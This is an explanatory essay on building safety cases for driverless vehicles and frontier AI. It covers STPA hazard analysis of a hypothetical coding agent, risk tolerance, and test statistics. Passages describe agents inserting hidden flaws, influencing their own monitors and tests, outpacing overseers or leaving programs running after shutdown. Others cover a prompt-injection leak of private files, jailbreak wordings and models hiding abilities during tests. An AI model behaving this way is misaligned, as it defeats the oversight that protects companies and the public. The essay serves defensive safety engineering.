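A driverless vehicle needs a safety case for the whole product. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, sets out what such a case should cover for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The developer must argue that the product is acceptably safe throughout its life, including during maintenance and after updates. The standard lists hazards and other topics that the developer must address, with many prompts for finding omissions. It sets no minimum driving score or number of test miles, so the developer must justify its own limits. People independent of the development team must assess the case, and after release the developer must keep measuring whether its claims hold.

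Aurora, an American company, used a safety case in deciding when to start running trucks without drivers. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" (*Driverless Safety Report*, 2025). In January 2025, Beuse wrote in *Aurora Informational Report* (2025) that the company was still closing "the few remaining claims". Aurora closed the safety case before it began driverless deliveries in Texas that spring, according to *Aurora begins commercial driverless trucking in Texas* (Awan, 2025).

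Aurora's safety cases have a much wider scope than SMIRK's. According to its *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*, the company considers the product from design to decommissioning, along with systems outside the vehicle, the people who run the service, and the organisation's processes and culture. It also prepares separate cases for test vehicles with a human operator and for driverless vehicles. The two may share most of their technology, but an argument that relies on an operator taking over does not hold for a driverless vehicle.

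Aurora made the launch decision itself. Its *Guiding the Industry* reports that the company validated its safety "Go" decision through its safety case framework. Aurora has also worked with Edge Case, a risk assessment specialist. According to their press release on Business Wire, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board but does not select projects or influence the contents of its reports.

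Aurora has published far more about the structure of its argument than about the evidence. FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut* describes a 75-page public report, issued as the company prepared to carry freight between Dallas and Houston. Aurora has not released the detailed evidence, so outsiders can learn what it set out to prove but cannot compare each requirement with its test result. In the SMIRK case, that comparison exposes inconsistent limits.

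Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Its safety team analyses the system's architecture, behaviour and operation, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025). *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes Waymo's "Case Credibility Assessment", which examines whether the safety case's claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy. Waymo also publishes comparisons between its vehicles' crash record and that of human drivers. This is stronger evidence than a summary of internal tests because it comes from real roads. But a company can collect this evidence only after putting vehicles on those roads, so it cannot use crash records to justify the first release.

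*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains the method BMW applied while developing and releasing its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. The paper warns that its examples give up some realism for clarity, particularly in their numbers. Another company could still learn from the method, but a critic could not use those numbers to judge BMW's car.

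### The BIG argument for general-purpose models

The York researchers have tried to extend this practice to models without a single purpose. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure that they call balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values, such as fairness and privacy. "Integrated" means connecting the technical argument to the social setting, and "grounded" means keeping the established methods of safety engineering. The structure has four linked parts:

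- **Ethics:** who benefits from the system, who bears its risks, and whether that distribution is fair.
- **The whole system:** what could go wrong where people use it, and what controls reduce the risk.
- **A purpose-specific model:** whether a model built for one job meets the requirements that the system places on it. This part uses AMLAS.
- **A general-purpose model:** whether its capabilities could lead to unacceptable outcomes, whatever the application.

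A developer can use either kind of model argument, or connect the two when it adapts a general-purpose model for a particular job.

Habli and colleagues show the value of these links with a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors give some patients drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden change in dose can cause serious harm. The researchers found that the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians on the same cases. After they altered the training to penalise such changes and gave the model information about the previous dose, its rate fell to 8%.

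Here the developers changed how they trained the model in response to a clinical hazard, rather than only testing for it before release. The remaining 8% is more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the developers would have to reduce it further or explain in a full safety case why it is acceptable.

The general-purpose part is less developed. It rearranges the four argument types from Clymer and colleagues into a GSN template, which the developer applies to each capability in turn. Habli and colleagues add that the developer must define "unacceptable outcomes" and say what makes an AI adviser credible, which the template does not do. Their main example of evidence is a government evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which testers used specially written prompts to get past its safeguards. A complete safety case would need more than this evaluation.

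Habli and colleagues think a model can be judged safe or unsafe only in relation to its use. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon causes harm only if someone has the intent and resources to act on the explanation. They recognise that some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight, is worrying in any setting. They want developers to show with high confidence that the model does not behave that way, then assess the safety risk once they know where people will use it.

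This division works well when a hospital or carmaker adds a model to its own product. It is less helpful when a developer offers a chatbot directly to the public, because the setting then includes almost anyone with an internet connection. An accurate description of that setting rules out few uses. The developer also cannot leave the assessment to a later stage, because its own release puts the model into use.

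### Which parts carry over

SMIRK's safety argument depends heavily on the system's narrow task. The system can only brake or not brake, so the team could define two hazards that cover both possible errors. The team used the operating conditions to decide which images to collect, which combinations to test, and what the safety cage should count as unfamiliar. A general-purpose model may write software in one conversation and discuss a user's medication in the next. Its developer has no comparable list of situations and often no single definition of a correct answer.

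Driving systems that accept spoken or written instructions fall between these extremes. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers systems that control a vehicle using camera images and free-form language. These systems must refuse dangerous requests from passengers. The study extends ordinary hazard analysis to cover such requests and uses the results to build a safety case for SimLingo, a research system. Users can phrase a request in countless ways, but the vehicle can only steer, accelerate or brake. Engineers can therefore start from dangerous movements and work back to the instructions that might cause them. A general-purpose model's outputs are not limited in this way, particularly when it can use other software.

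Several parts of the method can also be applied to systems without a narrow task. Suppose a developer wants to prevent its model from giving a novice practical help with making a dangerous pathogen. The developer can trace this hazard to specific requirements for the model's training and for a filter that checks its answers. It can justify a maximum failure rate before testing begins, and have a separate team write test questions that the people building the system never see. It can also log known failures and decide what should happen when the filter's confidence is low. Each step would let a reviewer ask a more precise question than whether the model is safe.

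The developer still could not claim that the questions cover every way of asking for help. SMIRK's testers could count 2,430 combinations because they had fixed the possible distances, speeds and angles. Nobody has a similar set of fixed values for human language, so the developer would need another reason to think its questions were representative.

AMLAS carries over more fully when the model is used for a specific task. A hospital that uses one to summarise patients' notes could identify a missed drug allergy as a hazard, set a limit on how often it may happen, and test the model on the hospital's own records. But AMLAS also requires the data requirements and development log, and the hospital did not train the model. It would have to get these documents from the developer or base more of its argument on its own tests and on the doctors who check the summaries.

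## What must be known about the system and its hazards first?

Before engineers write the argument of a safety case, they have to find out what could go wrong. They describe the system and its surroundings, identify the hazards, trace how each one could lead to harm, and rate how important it is to prevent that harm. They then set an acceptable level of risk, derive safety requirements, and record everything in a hazard log. In practice they repeat these steps, because a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, if they add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they must also consider what happens when the suppression system fails.

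Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that critical systems usually go wrong in this early work. They write that no modern aircraft has crashed because its makers failed to check the design against its safety requirements, and they trace the accidents to requirements that missed or underestimated a hazard. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor before its fatal crashes. Aircraft makers check their designs unusually thoroughly, so other industries may not share this record. But even a safety case with flawless reasoning can leave out a serious hazard if the requirements it starts from do not cover it.

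### Describing the system

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed an imaginary AI developer that uses a frontier model to write and review the company's code. They pieced the example together from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The model works as an agent that edits files and runs commands.

The description of the system has to cover much more than the model. American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because software is dangerous only as part of a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often draw the system's boundary too narrowly and leave out the people who use and run it. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the whole company, including the engineers who assign tasks, the safety team, the monitoring,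 the code review and the codebase. They assumed that the company already had reasonable safeguards, with logs of what the agent does, human approval usually required for code and unfamiliar commands, and a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) for at least some agents.

The details of a system determine which safeguards can work. OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review takes up to half an hour. At Anthropic, staff read roughly thirty summaries of flagged activity a week. A description that said only "the company monitors its agents" would leave out the delay at OpenAI and the limited human review at Anthropic.

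Writing the description can also expose gaps in responsibility. In the published documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could allow staff to use a model before its audit was complete, but no named role with the authority to cut back its use. Companies may have such a person without saying so publicly, but a safety case would need to name them.

### Finding hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

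Frontier developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found no systematic method in these frameworks. Older industries have several such methods. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a process and ask what would happen if a point in it had no flow, or more or less flow than intended. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each component could fail. These methods work less well when the harm comes from how the parts interact.

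System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in their *STPA Handbook*, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or software, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. An accident can happen when the commands fail to keep the process within safe limits, even if every part works as designed.

Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was meant to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs detected a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A search for broken components would have missed this hazard, because no component was broken.

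In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts list the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, then the hazards that could cause them. STPA defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst environmental conditions, which is narrower than "a potential source of harm". A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind blows the gas away from the town. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with no more than seven to ten hazards and not describing them as "unsafe", because the word hides what is wrong.

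For the coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses, including stolen intellectual property and loss of control over the company's own infrastructure. They then identified eight hazards:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- Its work enters the codebase without an effective independent check.
- Staff see important monitoring data only after software has filtered it.
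- The safeguards do not match the model's abilities or its freedom to act.
- The task goes beyond what the company has shown the agent can do.
- The agent acts faster than anyone can detect a problem and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitors or training data used to judge it.
- The company can no longer shut the agent down or undo its work safely.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command whom and what feedback they get in return. The safety team can stop the agent or replace its output. Engineers can give it instructions, change its permissions and stop it. The agent writes code and runs commands.

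The third step is to ask how each command could become hazardous. There are four possibilities: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Carlucci and colleagues examined seven commands, but approving a code change was not among them, even though one of their hazards concerns unchecked code. For an agent that also reviews code, this would be a serious omission. The four possibilities for that command might be:

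| How approval could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The reviewer rejects an urgent security fix, and the weakness stays open |
| Given when it should not be | The reviewer accepts code with a hidden flaw |
| Given at the wrong time | The reviewer accepts the code before the monitor has reported |
| Applied for too long | An automatic approval for routine changes stays in force after a new model replaces the old one |

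Finally, the analysts work out why each of these might happen. They consider four kinds of cause, which the coding agent illustrates:

- **A poor decision despite good information.** A safety officer sees that the agent must be stopped, but the company's approval procedure takes too long.
- **Bad or late information.** An alert waits in a queue behind hundreds of others.
- **A good command that does not take effect.** An engineer withdraws a permission, but the agent still holds a login issued earlier.
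- **A command that takes effect without ending the danger.** Someone stops the agent, but programs that it started keep running.

A safety team can stop an agent too late even if nothing breaks. Suppose the monitor raises an alert after 30 minutes, as designed, the officer follows the correct procedure, and the stop command works. If an automated system deploys new code after ten minutes, the harm has already happened by the time of the alert. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur in an AI system while every component in the control loop operates properly.

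The method does not guarantee a complete or consistent result. Carlucci and colleagues link a late stop command to three of their hazards, but not to the hazard it matches best, the agent outpacing its overseers. A developer who used their tables to find every cause of that hazard would miss the late stop command. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that other analysts could reasonably draw the diagram differently and find different hazards.

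In one study, a language model generated about 250 scenarios, the researchers checked them, and another instance of the model grouped them into 35 types. Using models this way saves labour but adds a source of error. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found, and more, at a much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so this is weaker evidence than an independent trial. Mylius cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is modest effort for the apparent benefit, though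 a defect's importance is easier to recognise after an incident. There is less evidence for frontier AI. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice.

Analysts can use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to look for gradual decline by examining how ordinary variations in people's work might combine. For example, over several months, a company might grant more exceptions to its permission rules, delete alerts that never caught anything, and give each reviewer more code to read. Each change could be sensible by itself, but together they would weaken all the safeguards at once. A safety case that treated permissions, monitoring and review as independent layers would then overstate the protection.

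The technique also revealed a weakness in how people review an agent's work. The agent supplies an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, so even a careful reviewer may miss a problem that the explanation leaves out.

### Rating criticality

Engineers need to know which safeguards matter most, because those deserve the most rigorous work. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that a critical system may need to be orders of magnitude more reliable than an everyday one. Developers need different methods to achieve this, because applying their usual ones more carefully is not enough.

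Industrial standards use integrity levels to make this decision. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function a level from 1 to 4 based on how much it must reduce risk. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 fewer than one per 100 million hours.

Under the automotive standard ISO 26262, engineers assign hazardous events levels from A to D based on how badly the event could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. An event gets level D if it could kill, could happen in everyday driving, and would be too difficult for many drivers to control. If at least 90% of drivers could control it, the level drops to C. The level determines the work required. At level D, for instance,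 the standard strongly recommends a stricter measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the software, and the safety assessor must be independent of the department that developed the product.

Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent to integrity levels in frontier developers' capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. They also note that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels. Both systems require more protection as the danger grows, but an integrity level is derived from a harmful event in a particular setting and sets the standard of work for a particular safeguard, whereas a capability threshold is based on what the model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk that often neglects the setting.

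The coding agent's model has the same abilities whether the agent can edit only a practice copy of the code or can edit the software that controls access to the company's most sensitive files, so a capability threshold would treat both cases the same. An integrity level would be low for the practice copy and high for the access controls. It would also set how reliable the barrier around those controls had to be, which few capability thresholds do. Thresholds help decide when to examine a model more closely, but they cannot replace a rating for each safeguard.

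Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their hazards because they thought any estimate of likelihood based on public documents would be misleading. Developers do not publish how often things go wrong. A company could start with its own incident records.

### How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Developers must first decide which harms to consider. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI companies' 2024 Seoul commitments for concentrating on existential risks from malicious users. They want companies to study representative uses as well, because a minor harm may become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale. They admit that comparing distress among many chatbot users with pollution and injuries from an AI-controlled chemical plant requires a difficult value judgement.

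Mylius gives a practical reason for a narrower scope. A developer that already knows of hazards that could do enormous damage should work on preventing those before it attempts full coverage. This is reasonable when time is short, but discarding lesser harms before tracing their causes is risky. The excess permission that lets a coding agent delete customer records might also let it switch off a monitor. A company that looked only for catastrophes could ignore the deleted records and so fail to discover that the agent has this permission.

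The list of losses also depends on whose interests the analysts consider. All six losses in the coding example fall on the company. Carlucci and colleagues limited the list in this way to keep the analysis manageable, and they recognise that it appears to understate the stakes. Leveson and Thomas allow the list to include any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable. A safety case would have to add harm to customers and the public.

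Some industries then set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Frontier developers rarely set a comparable risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and its capability thresholds served as vague, implicit limits.

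Many developers instead estimate marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, each increase can look small while the total grows unnoticed.

A fixed baseline can also mislead when the agent increases the number of code changes. Suppose human programmers and the agent both introduce a serious fault in one of every 10,000 changes. If the agent lets the company go from 1,000 changes a month to 10,000, the expected number of serious faults rises from one every ten months to one a month, even though each change is no riskier than before.

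#### When the harm is enormous and the probability tiny

Risk assessments often multiply the severity of a harm by its probability. Feakins and colleagues point out that an existential catastrophe would appear to have infinite severity. Any probability above zero would then make the risk infinite, and no system that posed it could pass the assessment.

ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) does not ease the problem if the harm is infinite, despite the suggestion that it does. It lets a duty holder stop once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they reduce, but no precaution can be disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the developer could never stop.

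A finite figure gives a usable sum but not a usable answer. Take the deaths of 8 billion people, and value each at the £1,336,800 that HSE used in its chemical plant example. The value of removing the risk would be:

| Probability of the catastrophe | Value of removing the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | £10.7 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £10.7 million |
| 1 in a trillion | £10,700 |

Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these probabilities for an event that has never happened, so the calculation could justify spending almost any amount, depending on a guess. It also treats human extinction as merely a large number of separate deaths, which many people would reject.

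Engineers can avoid relying on the product of probability and severity. Aviation sets a maximum probability for a whole class of catastrophic failures and requires that no single fault can cause one. Nuclear engineers choose "design basis events", the worst events a plant must be able to withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami.

The company with the coding agent could similarly assume that the model is trying to insert a hidden weakness, and require that no single reviewer or monitor be able to let it through. The company would then not have to estimate how likely the model is to try, which nobody can do. Someone would still have to decide which attacks are credible, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily list enough of them for AI. Covering enough attacks is difficult, but testers can at least make progress on it.

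Ziosi and colleagues describe robust decision making, a method planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners compare their options across many possible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them. A company might find that delaying the agent's access to live systems does little harm if the model is harmless and prevents a great deal of it if the model is not. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such techniques remain largely untested for frontier AI.

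#### Who sets the limit

Engineers can estimate a risk, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider whether it is tolerable to be a social and political question about who bears the risk and who benefits. Public attitudes also vary with the technology. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that people are 100 times less tolerant of a death caused by an autonomous vehicle than of one caused by a human driver. Britain worked out its general approach to tolerable risk through a public inquiry into nuclear safety.

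A company's executives can reasonably accept a risk to their own revenue, but they have a much weaker claim to accept one for people outside the company who would gain little from faster programming. Some researchers have proposed panels that include members of the public. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but for most harms the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

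### From hazards to requirements

Once a company has decided what risks it will accept, it must turn each hazard into requirements. Engineers first try to eliminate the hazard. If they cannot, they make the harm less likely or less severe. In STPA, analysts begin by reversing the description of the hazard. "The agent acts faster than anyone can intervene" becomes "overseers must be able to intervene before the agent completes any safety-relevant action". They then add a requirement for what must happen if the first one fails, such as slowing the agent down or holding back its work.

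These requirements are still too general to test. The company in the example could specify that no change to access controls, monitoring or training code takes effect until the monitor has reported and someone other than the requester has approved the change. In established industries, regulations and standards supply many specific requirements like this one. Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of such requirements one of the greatest difficulties for frontier AI safety cases.

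*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make a requirement enforceable, using the example of an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books a medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the other participants. It tells them the reason for the appointment, even though the calendar and email tools have both worked correctly.

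Emails must leave out private information unless the user agrees to include it. An AI model might misjudge what is private, so Doshi and colleagues propose labelling the data and having separate software inspect every use of a tool. The software blocks any email containing information that is private to someone other than the recipient. They tested the idea on a mathematical model of the system. An automated search soon found ways for private data to leak when these rules were absent, but found none among the sequences of actions it covered when they were in place.

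The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the software monitors every action. Doshi and colleagues also limit their proposal to agents with narrow tasks, because they think general-purpose agents are too hard to specify precisely. A coding agent falls between the two. Software could stop it from sending customer data to a public website, but no simple rule can establish that a thousand lines of new code are free of hidden flaws.

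### Keeping a hazard log

The hazard log connects each danger with the decisions made about it. An entry for the coding agent might look like this, with an invented ten-minute release time:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent acts faster than anyone can intervene |
| Possible losses | Stolen data; loss of control over company systems; harm to customers |
| Route to harm | A harmful change takes effect after 10 minutes, but the monitor reports after 30 |
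| Criticality | High for access controls, monitoring and training code; lower for internal documentation |
| Acceptable limit | No high-criticality change takes effect unchecked |
| Requirements | Hold each such change until the monitor reports and an independent person approves it |
| Evidence needed | Attempts to bypass the hold; records of how long checks take |
| Residual risk | The monitor and the reviewer may both miss a well-hidden flaw |
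| Duty holder | A named executive with authority to suspend the agent |
| Review when | The model, its tools, its permissions or the release process changes |

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a company also record its assumptions, how it identified the risks, and every later change to the record. Feakins and colleagues think frontier developers are well placed to keep hazard logs because they already publish test results and system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards. That material would help, but a system card mostly describes a model at release, whereas a hazard log has to show who is responsible for each unresolved hazard and what they have done about it.

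### When the system changes

A new tool can create a hazard without any change to the model. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on GitHub, a code-sharing website, in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing code are both normal tasks for a coding agent, but combining them created the danger. The number of pairs a company must examine grows from 10 with five tools to 190 with twenty, and longer sequences add more.

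Other changes affect different parts of the analysis:

| Change to the coding agent | What could now go wrong | What the company must reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| It gains access to the web | A web page could contain instructions to reveal private code | Which data may pass from one tool to another |
| It remembers earlier sessions | A mistake or planted instruction could affect later work | What it may store, and who can inspect and erase it |
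| It can edit live systems as well as practice copies | An error that once spoiled a test could delete customer records | The criticality of every safeguard that limits its actions |
| A thousand engineers use it instead of ten | Rare faults become regular, and reviewers fall behind | The acceptable fault rate and the number of reviewers |

The number of users matters even if each one does the same work as before. If staff can examine thirty sessions a week, they see 3% of 1,000 weekly sessions but only 0.03% of 100,000. The agent's code also becomes part of what it reads before its next task. Carlucci and colleagues warn that as the agent writes more of the codebase, its habitual errors may enter the tests that should catch them.

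Replacing the model can invalidate the analysis, even if the tools, permissions and users stay the same. The company adjusted its monitors to the old model's behaviour and may not know what the new one's mistakes look like.

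## How much confidence can tests justify?

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests. Take the hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' notes, where one hazard is a summary that leaves out a drug allergy. Suppose its staff try the model on 10,000 sets of notes and find no missed allergy. People could use this result to support four different claims:

| Claim | What it needs besides the clean result |
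|---|---|
| Nobody saw a failure | Nothing, though it means little unless the checkers would have noticed one |
| The model passed the test suite | A pass mark, and a reason for setting it there |
| Failures will be rare in use | Enough tests, and tests that resemble real use |
| Failure is impossible | A trial of every possible input, or a mathematical proof |

One of the first two claims can be true while the other is false, as happened when the experimental braking system SMIRK passed two tests in which the car hit the pedestrian. Testing cannot establish the fourth claim for a language model, which accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Even a proof would cover only what someone had written into the specification. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones's point that whether the specification describes anything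 useful is not a mathematical question.

A safety case usually needs the third claim, but some AI examples use the fourth. The cyber template, for instance, includes the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a developer can be more confident in a weaker claim. The developer could argue that the probability of harm above a stated size is below a stated figure, which evidence might support.

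### From clean tests to a failure rate

Suppose the model misses an allergy with probability *p* each time. One test is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants to know how large *p* could be without making its clean result surprising. By convention, statisticians take the value of *p* that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

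(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 10,000 clean tests, it is 3 in 10,000. If the hospital and others like it produce a million summaries, the tests are compatible with as many as 300 missed allergies. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the staff would need about three million clean tests.

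The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 0.03%, a run of 10,000 tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%, but that probability also depends on what the staff had reason to believe before testing.

The calculation still works after one failure, but the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 470 missed allergies in a million summaries. However, developers usually respond to a failure by changing the system, and the earlier tests then apply only to the old version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that most statistical models of debugging assume that repairs work. In a safety-critical system this assumption is dangerous because a bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. The only way Littlewood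 and Strigini see to rule this out is another long run without failures.

Three million tests would be impractical for a braking system on a test track, but a developer can put three million questions to a language model automatically. The marking then becomes a weak point. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has also made very long test runs feasible for ordinary software, so doubts about the test equipment and the marking now matter more than the number of tests. If the hospital's automatic marker detects only half of all missed allergies, each test is half as likely to reveal a failure, and the bound doubles to 0.06%. If the marker always misses allergies recorded under a drug's brand name, extra tests will never expose that kind of error.

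Government institutes have begun to standardise AI testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first guidance from an international network of these institutes. The guidance covers scoring criteria, model settings, test logs and ways of drawing out a model's full abilities. Following it makes results easier to compare and check, but does not reduce the number of tests needed to justify a given level of confidence.

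### When tests differ from real use

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the tests are independent and the testers draw them at random from the situations the system will meet. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider these conditions very demanding, even for a modest target such as one failure in a thousand. The testers must know how often each kind of situation arises, reproduce the system's real surroundings and judge every result correctly. They also need reason to believe the future will resemble the past.

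Tests are not independent if they are near-copies. Suppose the hospital's staff had only 100 real sets of notes and made 10,000 by rewording each one 100 times. If the model handles all the rewordings of a case in the same way, the staff have in effect run 100 tests. The bound is then 3%, which would allow up to 30,000 missed allergies in a million summaries instead of 300.

The second condition fails when the setting changes. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert results from one environment to the other. A hospital with many elderly patients on long lists of drugs therefore cannot simply adopt a reliability figure from a children's clinic. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* reports that a 2025 meeting of the institutes'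 directors reached a similar conclusion, that evaluators should design tests for the particular setting and reflect how real users interact with the system.

The rule does not apply to attackers, because they search for failures instead of meeting them by chance. Suppose a model should refuse to help anyone make a dangerous pathogen, but one wording in a million gets past its safeguards. A developer who tries 10,000 wordings at random has a 99% chance of missing every wording that works. An attacker who finds one can reuse it and share it, so the failure rate among attackers may be close to 100% soon after the developer's tests put it below 0.03%.

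Developers can hire people to attack the model before release. If skilled testers fail to break it in 500 hours, that is useful evidence about how much effort an attack requires. It does not give a failure rate, and it supports a conclusion only about attackers with similar skill, time and tools.

After an update, old test results may no longer apply. If the model is new, 10,000 tests of the previous one without a failure put no statistical limit on how often the new one fails. The developer can repeat the tests, or argue from the nature of the change that some of the old evidence still applies. That argument is easier to make for a corrected spelling in a menu than for further training, which can change the model's behaviour in areas the developer did not intend to affect.

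### The limits of proving very high reliability

Industries that face catastrophic accidents need failure rates far below one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to demonstrate aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. With 1,000 copies of the system running at once, it would still take more than a century. That calculation requires only roughly even odds that the system will run as long again without failing. For 95% confidence, testing would take three times as long under the 3/*n* rule.

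Repairing faults as testing reveals them brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure records from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run for 6,380 units of test time, and its expected time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, the total test time had risen almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 units. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

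A million copies of a program running at the same time would encounter a fault that rare about every two days. A widely used AI model operates at this kind of scale, so its developer may need a very low failure rate even when no single failure would be catastrophic.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody had a way to validate such extreme reliability in systems that depend on complex software. Eighteen years later they found the basic message still valid. They also corrected readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, and a nuclear shutdown program with a few lines of code allows much stronger claims than an air traffic control network. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to be 100 times more reliable than Sizewell B's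 had to be two decades earlier. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard IEC 61508 itself describes ultra-high reliability as difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

When the evidence falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see a few honest options for the people responsible: not using the system, using it while admitting that their confidence is limited, or setting a less demanding requirement and openly defending it as a political choice about acceptable risk.

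#### How aircraft get past the limit

Regulators approve aircraft, and the safety record suggests they are right to. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers combine tests with what they already know from studying the design. Without such knowledge, *n* hours of testing without a failure give about an even chance that the next *n* hours will also be failure-free. If the engineers are already 95% confident that the system contains no critical fault, the same *n* hours can support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours.

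The engineers also do not need to cover the aircraft's whole life at once. For the first year, when only a few aircraft are flying, they might need confidence in 100,000 hours of use, which requires 10,000 hours of tests. Each year of safe flying then supports a prediction for the next. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars, has objected that this exposes early users to a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the point but consider the practice ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable.

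Most of the confidence in this method comes from the engineers' prior knowledge. Suppose they are 95% sure the system has no critical fault, and the remaining 5% takes whatever form is worst for the prediction. After *n* hours of testing without a failure, the chance that the next 10*n* hours will also be free of failures is at least 96%, but it was already at least 95% before testing. If the engineers start out only 50% sure, the same tests guarantee a chance of about 60%.

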